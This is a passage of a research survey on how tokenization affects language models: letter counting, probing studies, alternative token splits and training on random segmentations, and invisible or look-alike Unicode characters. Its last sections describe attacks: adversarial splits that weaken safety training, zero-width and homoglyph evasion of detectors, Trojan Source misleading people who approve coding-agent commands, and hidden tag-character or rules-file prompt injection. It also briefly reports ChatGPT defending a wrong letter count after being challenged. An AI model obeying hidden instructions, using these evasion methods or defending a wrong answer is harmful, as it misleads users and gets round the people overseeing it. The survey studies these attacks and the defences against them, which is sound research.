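| Correlation with the correct answer | −0.340 | −0.170 | −0.126 |
| Correlation with number of tokens | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Correlation with average token length | −0.083 | −0.158 | −0.185 |
| Correlation with length of the letter's own token | n/a | −0.245 | −0.259 |

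For counting, the number of times the letter occurred mattered most, and the number of tokens made almost no difference. For finding positions, the best predictor was the length of the token that contained the letter. This makes sense because counting only requires knowing which letters a token contains, while finding a position also requires knowing their order.

CharBench is good evidence against a large effect of token count on counting accuracy for short words. It provides little evidence about words like "osphresiology", because its words have at most ten letters and rarely have many tokens. The correlation between accuracy and the true count could simply reflect undercounting. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to give counts that are too low, and a model that usually guesses "1" will be right whenever the letter occurs once.

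### Are the letters inside the model?

Models can often spell words they fail to analyse. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models to write out single tokens of at least five letters, one letter at a time. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41 percent of them perfectly, while Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.86 percent perfectly.

To find out where this knowledge was stored, Hiraoka and Inui used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a letter from the model's internal numbers. They began with the embedding, the row of numbers the model looks up for each token. In three of the models, a probe could identify a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80 percent of the time, but accuracy dropped with each later letter. After the lookup, a model adjusts the numbers in a series of layers, and probes on the later layers identified nearly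 all the letters. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose sharply a little under halfway through the layers. The model seems to assemble most of the spelling as it writes, instead of getting it from the embedding.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of knowledge in models counting letters. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They took the model's most probable next token as its answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent.

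The models did about that well. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Most letters in short, ordinary words appear only once, so "1" is a good guess. This probably also explains why Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 72 percent in CharBench.

Datta and colleagues then trained probes to predict the count. Each probe calculates

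z = W · h

where h is the list of numbers at one position in one layer, W is a learned table with a row for each possible count, and the highest score in z is the prediction. The test words did not appear in the probe's training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even when the model itself went on to give the wrong answer. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model they examined most closely, it stayed below 80 percent there.

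Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to get the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there. When the model was wrong, they measured the gap between the probability of its actual answer and that of the correct one. The gap grew in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer "1" by about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 percent in Llama 3.2 3B.

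Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. Datta and colleagues ran a prompt about the a's in "apple" and saved the internal numbers. They then ran the same prompt with "ada" in place of "apple", but overwrote the numbers in one part of the model with the saved ones. If the answer moves back towards the correct one for "apple", that part carries relevant information. They scored the result as

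P = (Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

where Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus the average score of its two closest rivals. Suppose Δ is 2 for the original prompt, −1 for the altered one and −0.85 after patching. P is then 0.15 / 3, or 0.05, so the patch has restored 5 percent of the difference. A negative P means that the patch made things worse.

Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token's position to another's. None of those examined specialised in carrying letter information from the word to the answer. Heads scattered over many layers had effects of under 5 percent, and one head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer had a negative effect of 10 to 15 percent.

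### Absent or unused

These experiments separate two explanations for a wrong count. The information may be absent, meaning nobody could recover it from the model's internal numbers, or it may be recoverable but have little or no influence on the answer. Tokenization removes the letters from the input, but Datta and colleagues argue that the count is still present in the middle layers and that the last layers suppress it.

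The first half of that argument depends on what the probes detect. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a probe's accuracy can be overrated. A simple predictor given only a word's length and the set of letters in it got the count right 67.6 percent of the time. Probes at the position where the model answers beat that figure in only 2 of 16 models. On a redesigned counting task, the simple predictor's accuracy was 40.4 percent, and probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models.

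So models do seem to hold information about letter counts, but less than you would infer from a raw probe score. Datta and colleagues used different words, so the 67.6 percent figure can't simply be subtracted from theirs. They kept the training and test words separate so that a probe couldn't memorise the answers, but it could still use word length as a clue.

"Suppression" may also be too strong a word. If the last layer always raises the probability of "1", the correct answer will lose probability even if nothing in that layer responds to the real count. The logit lens shows only that a default answer becomes the most probable one near the last layer.

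It is also unclear how far the result extends. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger models they tried, and in versions trained further to follow instructions, which scored around 40 percent. But 9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and these models had to answer in a single step. In CharBench, GPT-4o also had to answer immediately but did much better than the smaller models.

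### Teaching a model to count

If the letters are present but unused, a modest amount of training should help even with the same tokenizer. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on the number of r's in 7,790 English words and tested it on 7,790 others. Wrong answers fell from 1,188 to 57. They also trained separate versions on a and m, and tested each version on all three letters. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

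| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Training the model to count r's removed 86 percent of its errors on m. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, but that alone would not help it count m's. The model must already have encoded a good deal about where the m's were, and the training taught it to use that information. Training on r or m did almost nothing for the letter a, which is puzzling.

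In *STOCHASTOK*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) changed how the training text was tokenized. Their method, StochasTok, first tokenizes the text as usual, then picks tokens at random and replaces each with two shorter tokens from the same vocabulary that together spell the same thing. In the toy vocabulary used earlier to explain byte-pair encoding, "lower" is low|er, and StochasTok could turn it into lo|w|er. By default, the number of attempted splits is a tenth of the number of tokens. Training therefore shows the model the same word split in several ways, which provides much more evidence about what its tokens contain.

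Sims and colleagues trained small models of 50 million parameters with and without this step, then trained them all further on the same word games, using ordinary tokenization. A typical question asks which of four words has the most n's. The StochasTok models quickly became almost perfect, while the models with standard training did not. The method also worked on a model that had already finished 30,000 steps of normal training and was then trained for 2,000 more with StochasTok. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall.

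This is the clearest evidence that tokenization is a cause of the problem, because the models differed only in how their training text was split. But the largest model in these experiments was the size of GPT-2, and choosing among four words is easier than giving an exact count.

Rabe and colleagues tried supplying the spelling directly. In their "spelling bee embeddings", the model receives the average of two lists of numbers for each token:

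e(t) = ½ · (e_tok(t) + e_chars(t))

The first is the usual embedding. The second combines learned numbers for each of the token's first 16 bytes, adjusted for each byte's position. The vocabulary and the length of the token sequence stay the same.

They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on identical text. With the new embeddings, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 27.4 percent at counting letters and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent at naming the letter in a given position. The new model also gave the right answer for "strawberry", where the ordinary one answered "2". Both models scored zero out of 100 at spelling words backwards, usually because they wrote the word forwards.

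So a model can have the spelling in its input and still miscount nearly three times out of four. It also needs to learn a procedure for using the letters, and small models with ordinary training don't learn one well. Together with the GPT-4o result, this means tokenization can't be the whole cause, though it does make spelling harder to learn.

Spelling bee embeddings also improved the models' general predictions, by about as much as 8 percent more computation would. Most of that benefit may have little to do with spelling, because nearly three quarters of it remained when Rabe and colleagues shuffled the table so that each token received another token's spelling.

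### Writing it out or running a program

An easier remedy for users is to ask the model to spell the word before counting. Once the model has written the letters with spaces between them, each letter has its own token, which the model can refer back to. Models that write out their reasoning often do this without being asked. In SyntaxBench, reasoning raised accuracy on words of six or more tokens from 46.2 to 75 percent.

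Reasoning doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues also asked models whether a string reads the same backwards. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2 percent of the time when it answered directly and 88.6 percent when it reasoned first. With no examples, reasoning raised its score from 91.9 to 95.5 percent.

A model that can run code can avoid the problem. In Python, "strawberry".count("r") always returns 3. The model only has to copy the word into the program correctly, which it usually can unless the word contains a glitch token. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary code for the tasks their models performed worst on. In one of these tasks, extracting the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words, the best model succeeded 6.75 percent of the time.

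There seems to be no published score for how well the strongest models of late 2026 count letters. The closest benchmark is *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which gave 119 models 137 questions on the foundations of early reading and writing. GLM-5.3 got 136 right and GPT-5.6 Terra got 133, while the very small Llama 3.2 1B got 37. The benchmark doesn't measure counting, but its scores suggest that large models no longer have serious difficulty with basic knowledge about letters and words.

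Models still sometimes miscount letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September in which ChatGPT miscounted the e's in a word and then defended its answer, though one video can't show how often this happens. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the original strawberry question correctly but made mistakes on variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r. They suspect that developers had trained the models on the famous question. If so, "strawberry" is now a poor test, and a useful one would need words that aren't already well known as tests.

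### Maps, tables and phone numbers

Few people need a chatbot to count letters, but other tasks depend on the same ability. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) collects ten practical examples. In one, the model must mask the digits of phone, bank card and identity numbers in a document. In another, it reads a map for the puzzle game Sokoban, where each character stands for a wall, a box or the player. A tokenizer may combine several squares of the map into one token, so the model has to work out what is in each square.

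The table shows results for two pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 write out long reasoning before they answer, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 do not.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask private numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Answer questions about a Sokoban map | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
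| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Line up the columns of a table | 41% | 23.9% | 21% | 36% |

The masking task has the most obvious consequences. If a company had used GPT-4 to remove private numbers from its documents, about two in five would have contained a mistake, at least on texts like these. GPT-5 almost eliminated these errors, but it still couldn't reliably line up a table, which requires producing exactly the right number of spaces.

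Reasoning uses many more tokens, however. On the masking task, DeepSeek-V3 used an average of 241 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 used 3,216. On the Gomoku boards, GPT-4 used 472 and GPT-5 used 11,618. In one example from Hou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens trying to break down a single row of a board.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a better comparison is OpenAI's o4-mini, which Hou and colleagues ran at two levels of effort. The same model, with the same tokenizer, solved 42 percent of the diagonal Gomoku problems at the low setting and 97 percent at the high setting. A small 7-billion-parameter model gained much less. When the researchers controlled how long it reasoned about biological sequences, its performance peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

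Hou and colleagues designed the tasks to need little reasoning, so that failures would reflect problems with characters inside tokens. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because following a diagonal across a board stored as lines of text would be awkward even if every square had its own token. A direct test would give the same model the same board with the squares split into tokens differently.

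### How digits are grouped

The same issue arises with numbers, where grouping digits into tokens can interfere with the arithmetic method children learn at school. Sims and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "2", "20", "200" and "201" the IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667. These IDs don't show that 201 comes straight after 200, or that 20 and 200 are both a 2 followed by zeros.

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123|4, while 567 is a single token. To add 1234 and 567, the model can't just add the tokens "123" and "567", because "123" stands for 1,230 here. It has to separate 567 into 56 and 7, add 4 and 7 to get 11, carry the 1, and then add 123, 56 and 1 to get 180. The answer, 1801, is tokenized as 180|1, so the model has to write "180" before it has written anything about the digits that produce the carry.

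Grouping digits from the right would make this easier, because the last tokens in 1|234 + 567 would line up. Adding 234 and 567 gives 801, with nothing to carry into the next token, so the answer is 1|801. The comma in 1,234 marks the same grouping.

Sims and colleagues tested how tokenization affects addition by training copies of their 50-million-parameter model on multi-digit sums. With one token per digit, the model soon became almost perfect, but it scored close to zero when they tokenized the questions in any other way. With standard tokenization, accuracy rose slowly and steadily, as though the model were memorising one sum after another. With StochasTok, the model quickly became almost perfect, and it remained so on questions tokenized by methods not used in training.

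## The same text split into different tokens

In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lower" can be split into tokens in six ways, because "low" has three splits (low, lo|w and l|o|w), "er" has two (er and e|r), and no token spans the boundary between them. The tokenizer produces only low|er, the canonical sequence. All six sequences spell the same word, so researchers can test the effect of the split alone by giving a model one of the other five.

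### How fast the number grows

The number of ways to split a text is the product of the number of ways to split each word. If ten words can each be split in six ways, the whole text can be split in 6¹⁰ ways, or about 60 million. Real vocabularies contain many more short pieces, which allow more splits. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2's vocabulary and counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract.

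A program can count the splits without listing them. Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i characters, with N(0) = 1. Then

N(i) = the sum of N(j) over every j < i where characters j + 1 to i form a token

For "lower" this gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6. The last step adds the three sequences that end in the token "r" to the three that end in the token "er".

The probability a model assigns to a text is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. Geh and colleagues proved that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general. In practice, the canonical sequence usually accounts for nearly all of it. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated that ignoring the other sequences changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent in most cases, and by more for text with long, complex words.

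Models sometimes produce unusual splits themselves. Google's Gemma tokenizer cuts " tongueless" in the middle of "tongue", but the model gives that split a probability of 47.4 percent and gives " tongue|less" 51.8 percent. Geh and colleagues found that unusual splits become more common as the generated text gets longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

### Who can submit an unusual split

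Anyone who runs an open model can give it any list of token IDs, and some hosting companies also allow this. Fireworks AI accepts a list of integers instead of text as a prompt, according to its *POST /completions* documentation. OpenAI accepts token lists for only three old models, through an older interface that it last updated in July 2023. Its newer chat interface takes messages instead.

A chatbot user normally sends text, which the company's tokenizer splits in the canonical way, so the user can't choose a different split without changing the text. A host that accepts token IDs could also prevent noncanonical splits by decoding the IDs to text and tokenizing it again.

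Unusual splits also have ordinary causes. When developers remove or replace vocabulary entries after training, the model receives familiar words in unfamiliar pieces, as Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. GlitchPatch changes the split to avoid glitch tokens.

### How well models cope

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks. They either picked a split at random from all those finer than the canonical one or gave every character its own token. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average, and its accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

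| Model | Split | Average score kept | Science questions | School maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | canonical | 100% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| | random | 93.4% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| | characters | 90.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | canonical | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| | random | 87.7% | 62.1% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| | characters | 79.4% | 53.8% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
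| OLMo 2 7B | canonical | 100% | 77.0% | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| | random | 73.1% | 39.6% | 50.8% | 47.8% |
| | characters | 62.0% | 32.4% | 38.1% | 35.2% |

Qwen does remarkably well given that the input is unlike anything in its training data. OLMo does worse than the averages suggest, because 11 of the 20 benchmarks are multiple choice and a model can score points by guessing. The science questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25 percent. When the text is split into single characters, OLMo keeps 42 percent of its science score but only 14 percent of its margin over guessing.

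Safety training is also less effective when text is split into tokens in unusual ways, according to earlier work that Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*.

### Splits that improve the answer

Sometimes an unusual split helps the model. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B several tasks for which the canonical split seemed poorly suited, and changed the split without further training.

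| Task | Canonical split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials form a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For the first three tasks, the alternative tokenization used one token per character. For arithmetic, it grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left. That grouping should make carrying easier, as the previous section explained, and it nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

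Letter counting improved less. Giving each letter its own token removed about a fifth of the errors, but the model still miscounted the letters in more than one word in four. This fits the earlier evidence that models also lack a reliable counting procedure. But the new split may have introduced some errors, so hidden letters could have caused somewhat more than a fifth of the original ones.

### Why unusual splits still work

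This tolerance depends heavily on instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to base models, which had not had this training, the replies were barely readable. One began "I aam glade tio hear".

The base models had still recognised the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time at repeating a word that the researchers had split into characters, and the instruction-tuned version succeeded 92.0 percent of the time. In a second test, the models saw a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, and had to pick which was misspelled. The base version scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned version 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

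Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and instruction-tuned models both treat an unusual split much like a typo. A base model continues the text in the same style, so it produces more apparent typos, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however badly the user writes. To test this, they repeated the instruction tuning of a small Llama model without the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply. Given prompts split into single characters, this model spelled 7 percent of the words in its replies correctly, compared with 79 percent for the model tuned with the markers.

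Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked OLMo 2 7B through training. Its success on coding problems split into tokens in unusual ways rose gradually during pre-training and sharply with instruction tuning. Its success with canonical splits rose at the same points, so part of the improvement came from the model getting better at coding.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters. At each character and in each layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries that best matched the model's internal numbers. Between 51 and 97 percent of the canonical tokens appeared on these lists in the best layer, depending on the model and benchmark, which suggests that the models had put the words back together.

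Models also seem to use the reconstructed words. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed the part of the internal numbers that matched those words, as long as the removal started in the early layers. It also fell when they stopped the characters of a word from exchanging information in those layers. But the amount of reconstruction does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. Qwen2.5 7B recovered only about half of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56 to 71 percent and lost more than 30 points.

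### Differences between languages

*BHARATI* (2026) cites a finding by Petrov and colleagues that GPT-family tokenizers need 3 to 15 times more tokens for equivalent text in languages other than English. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore asked whether the tolerance seen in English extends to other languages. They tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six kinds of task, re-splitting the whole prompt each time.

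| Model | Average loss, random splits | Average loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These losses are relative to the normal score. The same Llama model lost about half as much, 12.3 percent, with random splits on the English benchmarks used by Zheng and colleagues, though some of the tasks differed.

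Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to fragmentation, meaning the average number of tokens per word, but their evidence is mixed. In English and Chinese, questions that the tokenizer had already cut into more pieces were clearly more likely to be answered wrongly after re-splitting. The association was much weaker in Basque and Italian. Heavily fragmented languages also tend to have less training text, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate the two causes.

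An unusual split is usually longer than the canonical one, and the extra length alone might lower accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi tested Qwen3 8B on science questions using only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. English accuracy barely changed, from 88.0 to 87.9 percent, while Hungarian fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent. They say that the accuracy gap between canonical and unusual splits "largely persists", but it seems to shrink by more than half in their results. Across 24 languages, average accuracy was 78.3 percent with canonical splits, 71.8 percent with random ones and about 75.5 percent with those up to 5 percent longer than the canonical split. Splits of nearly the same length probably also move fewer boundaries, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

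Qwen3's tokenizer already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid splits with its vocabulary, compared with around 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences have just one valid split. Qwen's accuracy in Gujarati hardly depends on the split because the canonical split is already so fine.

### Training on random splits

If models handle splits badly when those splits were absent from training, developers can add them to the training data. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) lists several such methods, beginning with subword regularization, which Taku Kudo introduced for machine translation in 2018. Subword regularization randomly draws a different split of the training text each time. In 2020, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita published BPE-dropout, which gets the same effect from an ordinary BPE tokenizer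 by randomly skipping some merges.

Suppose the toy tokenizer skips each of its three merges (l+o, lo+w and e+r) with a probability of 10 percent. If it skips l+o, it can't build "low" at all. The six splits of "lower" then have these probabilities:

| Split | BPE-dropout | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| low·er | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| l·o·w·er | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| lo·w·er | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| low·e·r | 8.1% | 16.7% |
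| l·o·w·e·r | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| lo·w·e·r | 0.9% | 16.7% |

A model trained this way would see some splits far more often than others. The amount of splitting is also hard to control. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout 50,000 times to one sentence, skipping half the merges, and got between 6 and 44 extra splits each time.

StochasTok, the method for teaching spelling described in the previous section, makes the number of splits easier to set, but it also favours some splits and misses others entirely. It always cuts one token into two. Steger and colleagues give the example of splitting "revolution" into re|vol|ution. Even if all three pieces are in the vocabulary, no series of two-way cuts can produce this split if "revol" and "volution" are not.

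They therefore designed two alternatives. StochasTok-Uni sets the number of cuts for each token, then samples uniformly from all the ways to make them. Uniform-K fixes the total number of extra splits and samples uniformly from the possible segmentations of the whole text, including ones that cross the canonical boundaries.

Their main test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the word games from the StochasTok study. They trained the model further on 10,000 questions, with ten random splits of each, then tested it on both canonical splits and splits drawn at random from all valid ones.

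| Splits used in training | Extra splits per token | Accuracy, canonical | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

With one extra split for every two tokens, the weakness almost disappeared, and accuracy on normal input did not fall. But random splits are a mild test. When the researchers chose splits that would cause wrong answers, the accuracy of the model trained only on canonical splits fell from 94 to 6.1 percent. The model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6 percent, though these splits made it answer many questions wrong.

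The new methods seem to work better because they cover more splits, not because they choose among them evenly. When Steger and colleagues gave StochasTok access to more splits, the model became more resistant to harder attacks. Choosing more evenly among the same splits had no significant effect.

Even worked examples in the prompt help a little, without any change to the model's weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.8 percent on deliberately harmful splits when its prompt included five examples with canonical splits, and about 50 percent when the examples had varied splits.

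### Costs and limits of the defence

The trained model runs at the same speed as before, since the tokenizer can go back to canonical splits after training. How much the extra splits hurt performance depends on the stage of training at which they are used. Steger and colleagues pre-trained a 50-million-parameter model with one extra split for every two tokens. Its perplexity on ordinary text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Accuracy on easy science questions dropped from 37.8 to 33.0 percent, and scores on three other benchmarks fell by 2 to 5 points.

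This happens because the model also learns to write unusual splits, which takes probability away from the normal ones. Further training can avoid this by varying only how the question is split and keeping the normal split for the answer, so for most developers it is the better stage to add random splits.

It is less clear that the protection carries over to other tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B further on about 1,100 English science questions, with up to 30 splits of each, and tested it in all the languages they studied. In the best version, accuracy rose from 78.3 to 81.8 percent with canonical splits and from 71.8 to 74.8 percent with random ones. The gap between the two grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 points, although they present the result as a gain in robustness. Their training was much lighter than that of Steger and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' results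 differ. Neither group measured whether a model trained this way is better at refusing harmful requests.

Steger and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far a change of split can move a model's output. It covers a transformer with a single layer, embeddings of limited size, and activation functions that never amplify a difference between two inputs. If at most k tokens change, the average worst-case change in the output is no more than

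γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

Here W is the embedding table, ‖W‖ measures how strongly it can magnify a difference, and d is the length of each row. C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the weights in the rest of the model. The proof first bounds how much k changed tokens can alter the embeddings, which gives the factor √2 · ‖W‖ · √k, and then bounds how much the remaining layers can enlarge that difference. Because the bound grows in proportion to √k, quadrupling the number of changed tokens doubles it.

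The formula applies to any model of this type, whatever splits its developers used in training, so it doesn't prove that random splits make a model more robust. Random splits would have to shrink ‖W‖, C₁ or C₂, and the theorem doesn't show that they do. A limit on the change also doesn't guarantee a correct answer unless the limit is smaller than the model's margin between its first and second choices.

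The proof also assumes that k changed tokens affect only k positions in the list, but splitting a token shifts every later token. For example, one extra cut turns low|er into lo|w|er, which changes the first two positions and adds a third.

Steger and colleagues provide better evidence for the mechanism. They split each of the 1,000 most common English words in 50 random ways and compared the model's internal numbers for the different splits. Further training on random splits brought those numbers closer together, especially in the later layers, but further training on canonical splits did not.

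## Characters that software reads and people cannot see

Splitting "lower" in an unusual way changes its token IDs but not its characters. The characters can also change while the word looks the same on the screen, because Unicode includes invisible characters and letters that look just like letters from another alphabet. A human reviewer can't see these differences, although the software receives every character.

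### What the characters are for

Zero-width characters take up no room in a line of text, but some of them change how the letters around them join. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of", but means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner in the middle. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, such as a family.

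Tag characters are invisible copies of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text. That use has largely died out, but the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales still depend on them. Microsoft (2026) explains that the Welsh flag consists of a black flag, five invisible tags that spell a region code, and a sixth that marks the end. The emoji therefore takes seven characters and 28 bytes.

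Variation selectors choose between versions of the preceding character, such as the plain and coloured forms of a heart. Direction controls set whether text runs from left to right or right to left, for example when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. Look-alike letters exist because alphabets share shapes. The Latin a has the Unicode number 97 and the Cyrillic а has 1,072, though they look identical in most fonts.

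Whether a character is invisible depends on the software that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tried 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found that 130 had no visible effect, but warns that some of these may show up in other programs.

Unusual characters also get into text by accident. In April 2025 the education company Rumi noticed that two OpenAI models were putting rare narrow spaces in their long answers. People took these for a secret watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*).

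### One word on a screen, in bytes and in tokens

Suppose the toy tokenizer from the first section also had an entry for each of the 256 byte values, as most current tokenizers do. It would treat three versions of "lower" like this:

| Version | On the screen | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Latin letters | lower | 108 111 119 101 114 | low·er |
| Zero-width space after the w | lower | 108 111 119 226 128 139 101 114 | low·226·128·139·er |
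| Cyrillic о | lower | 108 208 190 119 101 114 | l·208·190·w·er |

The zero-width space adds three tokens in the middle of the word. The Cyrillic letter changes the tokenization more, because the merge l+o no longer applies and the token "low" is not formed. A real vocabulary may have a single token for either character, but the model would still receive a different token sequence from that of the ordinary word.

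The mismatch between the person and the model exists before tokenization, because the bytes already differ and the difference doesn't show on screen. Tokenization helps explain why software then fails to recognise the word. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The detector caught every sample at first, but only 59 percent after look-alikes replaced a fifth of the characters. One would expect this drop if the detector had learned statistics about common tokens and was now receiving rare ones.

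The extra tokens can also push a text past the length limit of the software that reads it. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the software that scored each text could read only 512 tokens, so it cut off the end of 5.2 percent of clean texts and 99.4 percent of those with added zero-width spaces.

### From spam to source code

Spammers exploited these characters before researchers studied their effect on language software. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious links and so got them past Microsoft's filters.

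In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested systems for translation, toxic-content detection and other language tasks, including commercial products from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They inserted invisible characters, swapped in look-alikes, and used control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. One change could make a vulnerable model much less accurate, and three were enough to make most models useless. Google Translate translated "paypal", written with one Cyrillic letter, as the Russian word for "father". The changes lowered the toxicity score of one insult from 96.8 to 8.2 percent. Google's search engine found about 990 million results for "The meaning of life", but none when the phrase contained 250 invisible characters.

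Some of these systems replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. A tokenizer that starts from bytes keeps the character, so a language model can learn how people use it. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots often read a look-alike as the intended character. The chatbots still missed some look-alikes, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

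Also in 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described Trojan Source, an attack that deceives programmers. Direction controls can make source code appear in a different order from the one processed by the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that most compilers accept these controls inside comments and quoted text. It applies the idea to AI coding agents, which often ask a person for permission before running a risky command. If the request contains direction controls, the person may approve a command that differs from the one on the screen. The tokenizer plays no part in this deception, which depends entirely on the display.

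### Hidden instructions in AI products

A classifier might misjudge invisible text, but a chatbot might also follow instructions hidden in it. According to the security company Robust Intelligence (2024), the researcher Riley Goodside showed on 11 January 2024 that ChatGPT could act on text written in tag characters. Such text makes prompt injection, an existing kind of attack, harder to spot. The attacker puts instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant reading it treats them as if they came from its user. When the instructions are invisible, the user cannot notice them before asking for a summary.

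Coding assistants have a similar problem with rules files, which tell them how to write code for a particular project. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported that hidden characters in these files could lead Copilot or Cursor to insert malicious code. Developers share rules files, and a developer reading an altered one would see nothing wrong. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) began showing a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises developers to open the file in an editor that displays the hidden characters and check that each one is necessary.

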